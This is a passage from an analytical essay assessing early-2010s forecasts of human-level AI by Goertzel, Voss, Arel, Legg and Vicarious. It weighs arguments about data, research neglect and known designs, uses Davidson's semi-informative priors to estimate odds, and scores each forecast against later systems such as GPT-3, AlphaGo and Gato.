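Marcus objected that children need far less data than these systems. A child who heard 20,000 words a day until the age of 18 would hear about 130 million words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is about 1,700 times as many, and it was still worse at reasoning than most adults.

One reply is that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. Children also see things, pick them up and get answers to their questions. This must be part of the explanation, though children born blind also become fluent speakers. Another reply is that evolution has given children some of what they need before they are born, in which case a machine that starts from nothing has more to learn.

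For someone building a product, the best reply is that efficiency may not matter. If text is free and computing is cheap enough, a company can use 1,700 times as much text as a child does. But this works only where examples are plentiful, so it helps more with language than with household robots.

The comparison also weakens the argument from data in a way that these replies don't address. If 130 million words are enough for a child to learn language, then researchers had enough text well before 2010. They still needed either a method that could learn as much from it as a child does, which Vicarious was looking for, or enough computing to make a less efficient method work, which is how the GPT models succeeded.

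Marcus also doubted that big data would lead to understanding, saying, "There's just not enough data to brute force your way to scientific understanding." He described a captioning program that could identify a dog catching a Frisbee but took a street sign with stickers on it for a refrigerator full of food. He argued that such systems do well only on cases for which they have many examples. More examples wouldn't solve the problem for language, in his view, because there are infinitely many possible sentences and it takes a linguist to write down what each one means.

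Marcus was too pessimistic about language. Predicting the next word made the linguist's labels unnecessary, and language models can now summarise long articles, which he had said was nowhere near possible in a form people would trust, though people still disagree about how far to trust the summaries. His point about unfamiliar cases is harder to settle. A model trained on trillions of words will get fewer questions unlike anything in its training data, so it can do very well without being much better at handling them.

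### The limits of the text supply

In 2010 the web held more text than a small company could use, but the largest developers now need a substantial part of the text that exists. By the 20-to-1 rule, GPT-4's estimated training compute corresponds to about 8 trillion tokens, and Grok 4's would correspond to about 40 trillion if xAI had spent all of it on predicting text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a network of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

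Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would begin training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would support a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers who train smaller models on more text per parameter, as Meta did, will run out of text with much less compute.

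Companies can also have models produce new training data, usually called synthetic data. In an early version of this, Banko and Brill trained ten programs on a million words with correct answers, had them label the rest of the billion-word collection, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. Retraining on 100 million words raised accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2 to 97.2 percent, but retraining on 500 million lowered it to 95.9 percent. When they kept every label, including the doubtful ones, accuracy fell to 76 percent.

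Agreement among the ten programs was a weak check, because they had all learned from the same million words and could make the same mistakes. Practice with rewards allows a better check when a computer can verify the answer, for instance by running code or checking a mathematical proof. A developer can then generate new examples and discard the failures without relying on the model's own assessment. This is much harder for a legal argument or a history essay, which somebody still has to read and judge.

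## The argument that few people were working on general intelligence

The founders' fourth argument was that hardly anyone seemed to be trying to build AGI. Peter Voss called the number of AGI researchers "tiny", and Ben Goertzel said that almost no one had seriously worked on the problem. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and left AGI out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

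The founders thought this shortage explained why fifty years of AI research had not produced strong AI, since people had spent the time on other things. They also thought that easy discoveries probably remained, because so few people had looked for them, and that a little money would help a lot. A grant that pays for ten researchers might double the effort in a very small field, but it would make no visible difference to cancer research.

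Someone could accept one of these conclusions and reject the others. Suppose hundreds of able people had worked on AGI for twenty years, failed and moved on. The field would be nearly empty, so a small grant would multiply the number of people in it. But their failure would be evidence that the problem was hard, and they would already have tried the easy ideas.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) says that AGI was at first a primary goal of AI research, but that its technical difficulty led most of the field to turn to narrower systems. If so, the shortage of researchers was partly a result of the earlier failure, and the founders could not also use it to explain that failure.

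A founder could reply that the people who gave up in the 1970s had very slow computers. Legg's desktop with two graphics cards was roughly ten million times as fast as the machines researchers used even in the mid-1980s. Ideas that had failed on the old machines might work on the new ones, and people might not retry them for fear of looking like cranks. This is reasonable, but it depends on the growth of computing power, because a shortage of researchers alone would not show that the old ideas deserved another try.

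### How many people had tried

Goertzel's claim is hard to defend for the first two decades of AI. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College whose organisers hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. By the end of the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written a program they called the General Problem Solver. These researchers were few by modern standards, but they included the leaders of the field and were openly working on general intelligence.

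Some researchers kept working on general intelligence after it went out of fashion. Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in 1984, and it was still running in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues also list many projects that had ended by then. John Pollock of the University of Arizona worked from about 1995 to 2005 on OSCAR, a program meant to lead to agents with human-like intelligence. Juyang Weng of Michigan State University worked from 1998 to 2010 on two robots that were supposed to learn as children do, funded by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the American military's research agency. Stuart Shapiro's project at Buffalo ran from 1993 to 2013. Goertzel may have thought these researchers had the wrong approach, but they were certainly serious.

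Voss's claim that few people were working on AGI at the time holds up better. The AGI conferences were small. The 2009 survey drew 21 replies, and Müller and Bostrom's drew 72 from people who had attended in 2012. Not everyone fills in a questionnaire, but 72 respondents from the field's main event still indicates that the field was small.

The first attempt to count every active project, Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), came several years later and found 45. For the 2020 survey, he and his co-authors also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a code-sharing site. They found 72 active projects, but also that at least 70 had been active in 2017. The apparent growth from 45 to 72 therefore came almost entirely from a more thorough search. Six of the projects that the first survey missed had not yet launched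 a website in 2017. A count in 2010 would presumably have missed some projects too.

Most of the projects were tiny. The 2020 survey sorted them by size, based mainly on the number of full-time staff but also on funding, publications and other signs of activity.

| Approximate full-time staff | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
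| 50 or more | 4 |

Ten years after the founders' forecasts, the 68 AGI projects outside the largest size group had at most 985 people in total, counting each project at the top of its size range. The true number was probably much lower, because some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby. The four projects in the largest group were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

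But this low figure depends on whom the survey counted. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were so many that they would have dominated the results. They excluded Google Brain, one of the best-known AI research groups, as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". The rule is sensible for a survey of AGI projects, but it makes the total depend on what researchers say they are working on, and Legg had explained why many preferred not to disclose this.

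### How much neglect improves the odds

Suppose the founders were right that very few people had tried to build AGI. We can use a method from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) to estimate how much this should raise the chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy, imagined a person isolated since 1956 who received only yearly updates on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He then asked what probability that person should assign to AGI by a given year.

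In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The result therefore depends on the initial estimate, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a rule of this kind to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before. His rule starts with even odds. Applied to AGI, it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

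Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He looked at eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, after a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he assumed a more cautious 25 percent chance of reaching such a goal within a century, which gives 1/300. He also considered how often mathematicians solve well-known conjectures, which suggested 1/170, but he thought mathematics was a poor guide to AGI. He called all these arguments weak and thought a reasonable person could choose a figure higher or lower by a factor of three or more.

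If the first-trial probability is 1/N, and n trials have already failed, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

(This uses Davidson's usual setting for how quickly to learn from failure.) At one trial a year from 1956, there had been 54 failures by the start of 2010. The chance of AGI within the following ten years was then

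10/(300 + 54 + 10 − 1) = 10/363 ≈ 2.8%

Now suppose that hardly anyone had worked on AGI, so that all the effort since 1956 amounted to only 5 trials, and that a surge of new researchers would supply 50 in the next ten years. The chance becomes

50/(300 + 5 + 50 − 1) = 50/354 ≈ 14%

This is five times as high, which gives real support to the argument from neglect. But it is still far below the 80 percent that Goertzel gave for a well-funded project.

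Nearly all of the increase comes from the expected surge. If we reduce the past failures from 54 to 5 but keep only 10 trials in the next decade, the chance rises from 2.8 to 3.2 percent. Someone who starts with a low estimate already expects many failures, so it makes little difference whether 5 or 54 have happened. On this method, the founders had little need to explain why the long failure of AI should not count against them, though they spent some effort doing so. Sceptics who pointed to fifty years of failure had a weak argument for the same reason.

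The first-trial probability matters a great deal more.

| First-trial probability | 54 past trials, 10 in the next decade | 5 past trials, 50 in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 32% |
| 1/50 | 9% | 48% |

Davidson thought that a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. Reaching 80 percent, even with the surge, would require a first-trial probability of about 1/8. Laplace's rule, which gives the first trial even odds, yields 89 percent. Neglect of the field can therefore support Goertzel's figure, but only if one assumes from the start that AGI is quite easy. If the first-trial probability stays at 1/300, the next decade would need to include about 1,200 trials to reach 80 percent.

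Even 50 trials in ten years would have taken more money than the founders were asking for. Davidson also considered measuring effort in researcher-years, counting each 1 percent increase in the total work ever done on the problem as one trial. This measure supports part of the argument from neglect, because a field with little work behind it can increase its total quickly. He took 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in American research since 1930, as a normal rate. Fifty years of growth at that rate would multiply the total by about eight.

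Suppose that people had done 500 researcher-years of serious work on AGI by 2010. To fit fifty years' worth of normal growth into the next decade, they would have had to raise the total to about 4,100, which would have taken 360 people working full-time for ten years. Goertzel's $3 million a year would have paid for 30 people at $100,000 each, with nothing left for computers. If people had already done 50,000 researcher-years of work, the same proportional increase would have taken 36,000 people. Neglect therefore made rapid progress cheaper, but still too expensive for a company the size of Novamente to achieve alone.

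There are good reasons not to take these percentages too literally. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online guide to the method, called the whole approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability that tells us about later trials. Davidson admits that the chance of success would not be the same in every trial. He also tried modeling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. That made early success much less likely, but after a few decades the two versions gave yearly chances within a factor of two of each other. An error of that size would not be enough to justify a forecast of 80 percent.

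A more serious limitation is that the method is meant to exclude any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, such as the workable designs Goertzel and Voss believed they already had. If their confidence came from those designs, the number of other people working on AGI would matter much less.

### Where the researchers and the methods came from

The surge did come, though hardly in the form the founders had proposed. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by an average of 11.4 percent a year over the two decades to 2019, according to figures Davidson takes from the AI Index, an annual report on the field. At that rate, output nearly triples in ten years. But the number of projects that openly aimed at AGI barely changed between 2017 and 2020. The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mostly because their leaders retired or moved to other work. Itamar Arel's project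 was among those that stopped.

AGI research grew mainly inside a few companies. DeepMind had several dozen people at the end of 2013, and both it and OpenAI now employ thousands. Their budgets grew even faster. Davidson notes that spending on computing for the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $4.6 million, one and a half times what Goertzel had wanted for a year of research. The founders were right that more people and money would speed up progress, but the field ended up using far more of both than they had suggested.

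Most of the decisive methods came from researchers who did not say they were working on AGI, although Voss had said that mainstream machine learning did little for it. A university group developed AlexNet and entered it in an image-recognition contest. Researchers at Google developed the transformer while trying to improve machine translation. Several of them belonged to Google Brain, which the 2020 survey left out. In 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and Google Brain's researchers became part of one of the world's largest AGI projects.

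Legg had correctly looked to machine learning for progress. When a reader of his 2009 post asked what to study, he recommended papers on deep networks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a textbook on reinforcement learning by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. All four were university researchers in machine learning. He told another reader that the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience. He agreed with Voss and Goertzel that few people were openly trying to build AGI, but did not conclude that few were doing work that would help.

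In 2010, few people had AGI as their goal, but many more were improving the techniques that later systems would use. This weakens the argument from neglect more than any count of AGI projects does. Other researchers may have already made some of the easiest discoveries, or been about to make them. A few million dollars for a self-described AGI project would also have been a much smaller proportional addition to the work that turned out to matter than to AGI research alone.

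The founders can reply that mainstream researchers had these techniques but did not do enough with them. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI, whose stated aim was AGI from the beginning, used it to train a series of GPT models on ever larger amounts of text. A company that wants general intelligence has a reason to spend millions of dollars on a model with no particular product in mind, whereas one that wants a better translation service can stop when the translations are good enough. The work on scaling laws also came from OpenAI and DeepMind. On this view, neglect of general intelligence had held the field back, and progress sped up once well-funded laboratories took the goal seriously.

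The timing fits this account and is the founders' best argument. But the laboratories' aim of building general intelligence and their money arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. The 2020 survey offers a rough comparison. Most of its 72 projects had the same aim without much money, and few people outside the field have heard of them. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were as large as DeepMind and OpenAI by the survey's measure, but they worked on simulating brains, and neither produced a system with a range of abilities close to GPT-3's.

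## The assumption that the design was already known

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project had plenty of staff and money, but their method did not lead to general ability. The same could happen to an AGI company despite faster computers, cheap rented computing, more data and a nearly empty field. These advantages let a team try its ideas sooner, but they justify predicting a date only if someone already knows roughly what to build.

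Suppose a team can build and test five designs in ten years, and each has the same chance p of leading to AGI, however the others turn out. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^5

Suppose a team can test five designs, each with an independent chance p of working. For the team to reach the 80 percent that Goertzel gave for a well-funded project, p has to be about 28 percent. If cheap computing lets the team test twenty designs, p only has to be about 8 percent. But p depends on how much the designers already understand, and nobody can work that out from the price of a graphics card.

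Arel thought researchers already understood enough that only focused engineering remained. Goertzel also believed the necessary ideas existed, and saw funding as the obstacle. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), Voss had written that existing hardware and software were adequate given the right design. He described his company's key innovation as its selection and integration of established technologies, and expected the solution to seem "rather obvious in retrospect".

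Legg disagreed in part, since he considered the right algorithms the main open question. When a reader posted a list of steps toward AGI under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg replied that there was a large gap between such a sketch and a convincing design. But he also thought the search was getting easier, because each hint from neuroscience reduced the number of designs to consider. For example, the brain uses reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can be part of a design that works. If each hint halves the number of candidates, ten hints leave about a thousandth of them, though that could still be a great many.

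The experts did not agree on a design either. Sandberg and Bostrom asked their respondents in 2011 how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain. Eight expected a very close copy, twelve a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve something completely artificial. Respondents at AGI-09 had strongly favored designs that combine several approaches, as Goertzel's did, but many of those respondents came from his research community.

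### What each venture proposed to build

Arel's design had two parts. The first was a deep-learning module that inferred the state of the world from present and past observations. It used past observations because a robot's camera shows only some of what matters, and two identical pictures can call for different actions depending on what happened a minute earlier. The module, called DeSTIN, was a hierarchy of similar units, the lowest of which learned recurring patterns in small patches of an image.

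A reinforcement-learning module then uses the inferred state to choose an action. One standard way to learn such choices, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action the program adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the new state is 10. With γ at 0.9, the reward and the discounted estimate add up to 1 + 9 = 10. With α at 0.1, the program moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards 10, to 5.5. After many repetitions, a reward at the end of a task raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it.

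Goertzel's OpenCog had many more parts. Its modules shared a knowledge store called the Atomspace, whose nodes and links represented concepts, relations and pieces of program. One module reasoned with uncertain facts, another evolved small programs, and a third allocated processing time among items. Goertzel's team also worked on connecting DeSTIN to OpenCog to handle vision.

He expected the modules to help one another overcome combinatorial explosions, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) sets out this idea, with a separate mechanism for each of several kinds of memory, such as facts, procedures and episodes. Suppose one module is searching for a program 20 steps long, with 10 options at each step. The 10^20 candidates would take about three million years to test at a million per second. If another module uses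 knowledge of the task to rule out all but three options at each step, about 3.5 billion candidates remain, and the search takes about an hour.

But the other module has to rule out the right options, and Goertzel called the idea that such integration would produce childlike intelligence a conjecture. By 2013, about 40 percent of the OpenCog design existed as code. That figure is a poor measure of how close the project was to its goal, because the modules were supposed to work well only in combination.

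Voss's adaptive engine stored everything it learned in a single network that grew as it ran. Sensors, which he called probes, turned a scene into a list of numbers describing its features. The engine compared this list with the patterns already stored. If one was close enough, the engine adjusted it slightly; otherwise, it could add a new one. It linked patterns that occurred together or in sequence, deleted those that proved unimportant, and used reinforcement learning to connect patterns with actions.

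According to Voss, a prototype on one ordinary PC could process several complex patterns per second against a store of more than a million features. He planned to test the engine in simple two-dimensional worlds. In one test, it would monitor a building. It would learn the normal state by exposure and minor disturbances from examples, and raise an alarm at anything else. He left language and formal logic for later because he thought they were elaborations of the same basic abilities.

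Vicarious's vision program used a generative model, which represents how an image is produced. It described the outlines and surfaces of objects separately, and it read overlapping letters by searching for the arrangement that best accounted for the picture. In 2017 the company published its results on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. The program read 66.6 percent of the CAPTCHAs from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. Researchers generally consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can read 1 percent of them. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, the program outperformed deep networks while using about 300 times less training data.

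That supports the company's claim about learning from few examples, at least for text. It is weaker evidence for a route to AGI, because Google researchers had already reported 99.8 percent accuracy on the hardest type of reCAPTCHA with a conventional deep network trained on millions of examples, and neither program could do much besides read text.

In 2009, Legg had an outline of a design but not a finished one. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He saw the cortex as the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models good enough to fill its role. These models would learn how events unfold over time, at several levels of detail, and reinforcement learning would use what they had learned to choose actions.

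### From toddler to adult

Several of these plans aimed first for a machine with the general abilities of a small child. Arel expected his "baby" AGI to reach adult level about five years later. Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents whether any milestone would make human-level AI likely within five years. One wrote "Toddler AGI", and another wanted a machine equal to a child of seven or eight. Others named animals, from a mouse to an ape, and one answered no.

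The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers might simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educate it. This is appealing because a toddler becomes an adult without anyone redesigning its brain, so a machine that learns as well as a toddler should need only teaching. It might learn faster than a child, because programmers can copy what one machine has learned into others.

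But a toddler's brain keeps forming and pruning connections for years, as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges, so it differs from an adult's in more than the information it holds. A machine could also match what a three-year-old does without being able to learn like one. Programmers might get it to stack blocks and answer simple questions using methods that would never enable it to learn algebra.

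The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that they can get from an early success to their final goal by continuing the same work. Dreyfus said that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. In the 1960s, AI programs solved small problems in tidy artificial settings, and their developers expected the same methods to work on large ones. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the field had made any progress toward AI since then.

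Voss had already given the best answer to this objection, arguing that animals and people share the same basic machinery for processing patterns and that human thought requires only modest changes to an animal's brain. As evidence, he cited genetics, the timetable of evolution and the development of children. On this view, building animal-level intelligence is most of the work of building human-level intelligence, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce apes and only a few million more to produce people.

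This is good evidence that the step from ape to human was short for brains built like an ape's, but it doesn't show that the step is short for a machine that matches some of an ape's behavior in another way. The AGI researchers knew of this difficulty. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from the cognitive architecture specialists John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest, but they leave that problem to individual projects.

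Dreyfus also went too far. Some early successes do lead to further progress, and the only way to find out which ones is to keep working and measure the results. The founders had no good way to measure them.

### Progress that nobody could check

Voss expected a general system to look unimpressive for most of its development. He told Emerj that narrow applications were "preferable and more effective" until a system came close to human level. In his 2002 chapter, he explained that generality reduces efficiency. Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose disease.

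Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, proposed another explanation, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". If a system's abilities come mainly from its parts working together, a system with most of the parts might perform hardly better than one with a few. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still considered it fairly straightforward to test for human-level AGI, for instance by seeing whether a robot could graduate from school, but found measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic".

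Both explanations may be correct, but they made it hard for investors to judge a design by its results. A sound design that was 40 percent complete would perform badly, and so would a hopeless one. Poor results were therefore not evidence against a founder's design, but he also had no good results to support it. His confidence had to come from the theory, which outsiders could judge only by studying it at length and which Voss kept partly secret.

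The roadmap paper was an attempt to fix this. Adams and colleagues laid out human development on a chart. One axis followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from an infant's first movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from their culture. They then placed their test scenarios on it:

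- A program learns many video games from the picture, the sound and the score, including games its developers have never seen.
- A robot or virtual character attends a preschool with blocks, balls and people to talk to.
- A system works through a grade-school reading curriculum and takes the usual tests.
- A system watches a cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a story into pictures.
- A virtual student takes part in a real high-school class.
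- A robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the owner's taste.

The final goal was Nilsson's, a system that could do ordinary paid jobs. For each scenario, researchers would write tasks covering 14 areas of ability, such as memory, social interaction and reasoning. In one task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. Doing well on tasks covering a quarter of the areas would count as "interesting AGI progress", half as very substantial progress, and 90 percent as nearly reaching the goal.

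These thresholds were informal, and the researchers admitted that their list of abilities was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. They also saw that someone could cheat by writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a switch to choose between them. They hoped broad tasks that required learning would discourage this. They declined to say in what order a system should acquire the abilities, because rival projects worked in different orders. The chart could therefore show how much a system did, but not how long the rest would take.

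They left most of the tasks and scoring for later work, and most of the projects have ended with the problem still unsolved. Fifteen years later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that there was still no clear framework for measuring such progress.

### The methods that worked

DeepMind's first well-known result came close to the roadmap's video-game test. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A deep network used the last four frames to estimate Q, the expected future reward, for each joystick action. The program improved these estimates with a version of the Q-learning rule. It also stored past play and trained on random samples of it, since consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently.

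The program beat earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 a larger version had learned 49 games and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. According to the roadmap paper, nobody had yet shown a scalable way to learn the long-term consequences of actions, so this was progress by the field's own standard. But the program had to learn each game from scratch, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of moves before earning any points.

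AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined several methods. One network learned from about 30 million positions to predict strong players' moves, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The program used both to guide a search through possible continuations, examining only the promising ones. Goertzel had hoped that components would help one another in this way, although AlphaGo's did so only within a single game.

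The transformer of 2017 was a new way for a network to process a sequence. For every token, it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query q with the key k of each token in the passage, and turns the results into weights:

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) ÷ Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

The lists have length d, and the weights add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to average the tokens' values. In "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too wide", the network has to connect "it" with "cup". If q·k/√d is 2 for "cup" and 0 for "box", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network learns from its training text how to compute queries and keys that give useful weights. Earlier language networks mostly worked through a passage one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training,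 which suits graphics processors.

A transformer that has only learned to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-3 further. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that would rank highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

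### Who had named the right ingredients

Legg's outline fits these systems best. A language model is a learned generative model, and reinforcement learning then shapes what it does. The Atari result is weaker evidence of his foresight than it appears, because he had helped choose DeepMind's approach. The GPT models are a better test because another company developed them. However, they make little use of the techniques he listed in 2009, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. He also expected a model of perception and events over time, but the first models with broad abilities learned from text.

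Arel also had the two main ingredients, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and combined them in much the same way as DeepMind's Atari program. But DeSTIN never became widely used, and the transformer arrived eight years after his forecast. Knowing the ingredients still left him a long way from a design that engineers could simply build.

Goertzel's design used neural networks mainly for perception and other modules for reasoning and language. In the GPT models, one network does nearly all of this work. He may yet prove partly right about combining components, because developers now connect language models to search engines, stored notes and programs that run code.

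Voss criticized mainstream neural networks most strongly. His engine was also a kind of network, but he objected to fixed structures and to the field's "overwhelming focus on back-propagation", which adjusts each connection by working backward from an error. All the successful systems above were trained with back-propagation. His other choices had mixed results.

| What Voss wanted in 2002 | What he rejected | How OpenAI built GPT-3 |
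|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the system acquires | Hand-built databases and coded skills | Acquired from text |
| Learning without a teacher | Examples that people have labeled | No labels needed |
| Continuous learning from interaction | Learning in batches | Batches, then fixed |
| A network that reorganizes itself | A fixed network | Fixed network |
| Data the system selects | Data that people select | Selected by developers |
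| Animal-level abilities first | Language first | Language first |

Voss was right that learned knowledge would work better than knowledge typed in by hand. But he also advised postponing language research, which he called "a costly sideshow" at that stage. That advice was the most serious mistake on the list, because text gave developers an enormous supply of examples and a task that needed no robot.

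Voss has kept to his approach. He now runs Aigo.ai, and the podcast Austin Next describes him as promoting "cognitive AI" and systems that learn in real time. The lack of real-time learning remains a fair criticism of language models, whose connections normally stay fixed while people use them. But Aigo's main published use is much narrower than his goal. Andrew Grill, who interviewed him for *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence*, said its assistant handled millions of customer-service inquiries for household brands.

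Goertzel's team has rewritten OpenCog as OpenCog Hyperon, which keeps the shared store of knowledge and can spread it over many machines. Hyperon also has its own programming language, MeTTa. The team released an early version in 2024. Hyperon can use language models as components, but it has not yet shown a comparable range of abilities.

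## How the forecasts fared

Nobody had built a human-level AGI by the end of 2019, when the ten-year forecasts of Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel ended, or by the end of Peter Voss's decade soon afterwards. But all three forecasts were conditional on funding, and Shane Legg's runs into the 2030s, so the dates alone don't show who was wrong.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
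| Arel: "baby" AGI, if funded | 2012 to 2014 | No program learned in the general way a small child does | Untested |
| Arel: human level, if funded | 2019 | No such system | Untested |
| Goertzel: 80% chance of human level, if funded | 2019 | No such system | Untested |
| Voss: human level, if funded | About 2020 | No such system | Untested |
| Vicarious: human-level object recognition | 2016 | Another laboratory beat a person on one test in 2015 | Met on that test, missed in general |
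| Legg: proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Separate systems had most of the abilities | Missed |
| Goertzel: human level, if funded | 2025 | No such system | Missed |
| Goertzel: 70% chance of human level at existing funding | 2029 | Funding grew enormously | Open, but the condition has failed |
| Legg: human level | Most likely 2025, range 2018 to 2036 | Disputed | Open |

"Untested" is a generous verdict. It means only that nobody funded the forecaster on the terms he set.

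Goertzel's 2025 date deserves a harsher verdict because by then he had raised more money than he once asked for. He doesn't claim that the forecast succeeded. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, written in January, Goertzel (2026) considered a breakthrough that year possible but not probable.

### Two forecasts that did not depend on money

Vicarious said in 2011 that it would take five years to match people at recognising objects, and Microsoft seemed to do it in 2015, a year early. In that year's ImageNet contest, the top five guesses of Microsoft's ResNet network missed the correct label for 3.6 percent of the photographs, compared with a usual figure of about 5 percent for a human. AlexNet had missed about 15 percent three years before.

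That human figure came from one man, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on several hundred photographs before labelling 1,500 more. A second person with less practice missed about 12 percent of a smaller sample. The 1,000 categories include about 120 breeds of dog, so some of the human errors came from not knowing the names of breeds, and others from failing to see what was in the photograph.

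The ImageNet contest scored programs on naming the main object in a photograph from a fixed list. It didn't test whether they could recognise the same object upside down or half hidden. In 2019 researchers at MIT released ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or left in unlikely rooms. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it. So the forecast came true for one test but not for the ability Vicarious had described. The company's best-known result, on distorted text, came only in 2017.

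Legg's proto-AGI was to combine learned vision, hearing, movement and language with some ability to solve new problems. By the end of 2019, laboratories had programs that had learned the first four, but no single program combined them. OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that wrote passable paragraphs, and a robot hand that could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules, but it needed a separately trained network for each game.

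Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022, was the first system that looked much like Legg's description. A single network of about 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, held a clumsy conversation and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. But Gato could not process audio, and it usually needed further training to do a new task.

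How much this matters depends on how strictly one scores a forecast with several parts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes the rule used in the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, that a prediction with several conditions must satisfy all of them. Under that rule, the review's own ten predictions for the past year scored two hits, five partial hits and three misses. By the same standard, Gato was not Legg's proto-AGI either. Google came closer in 2025 with Gemini Robotics, which added control of a robot's movements to a model that already handled pictures, sound and text.

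Legg's forecast was too early by about two and a half years if Gato counts, and by about five if only Gemini Robotics does. A determined team might have been able to join the pieces together in 2019, but Legg had said what he expected to see, not what such a team could have made. The error was still respectably small for a forecast made eight years ahead about a kind of machine that nobody had yet built.

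### What became of the money and the companies

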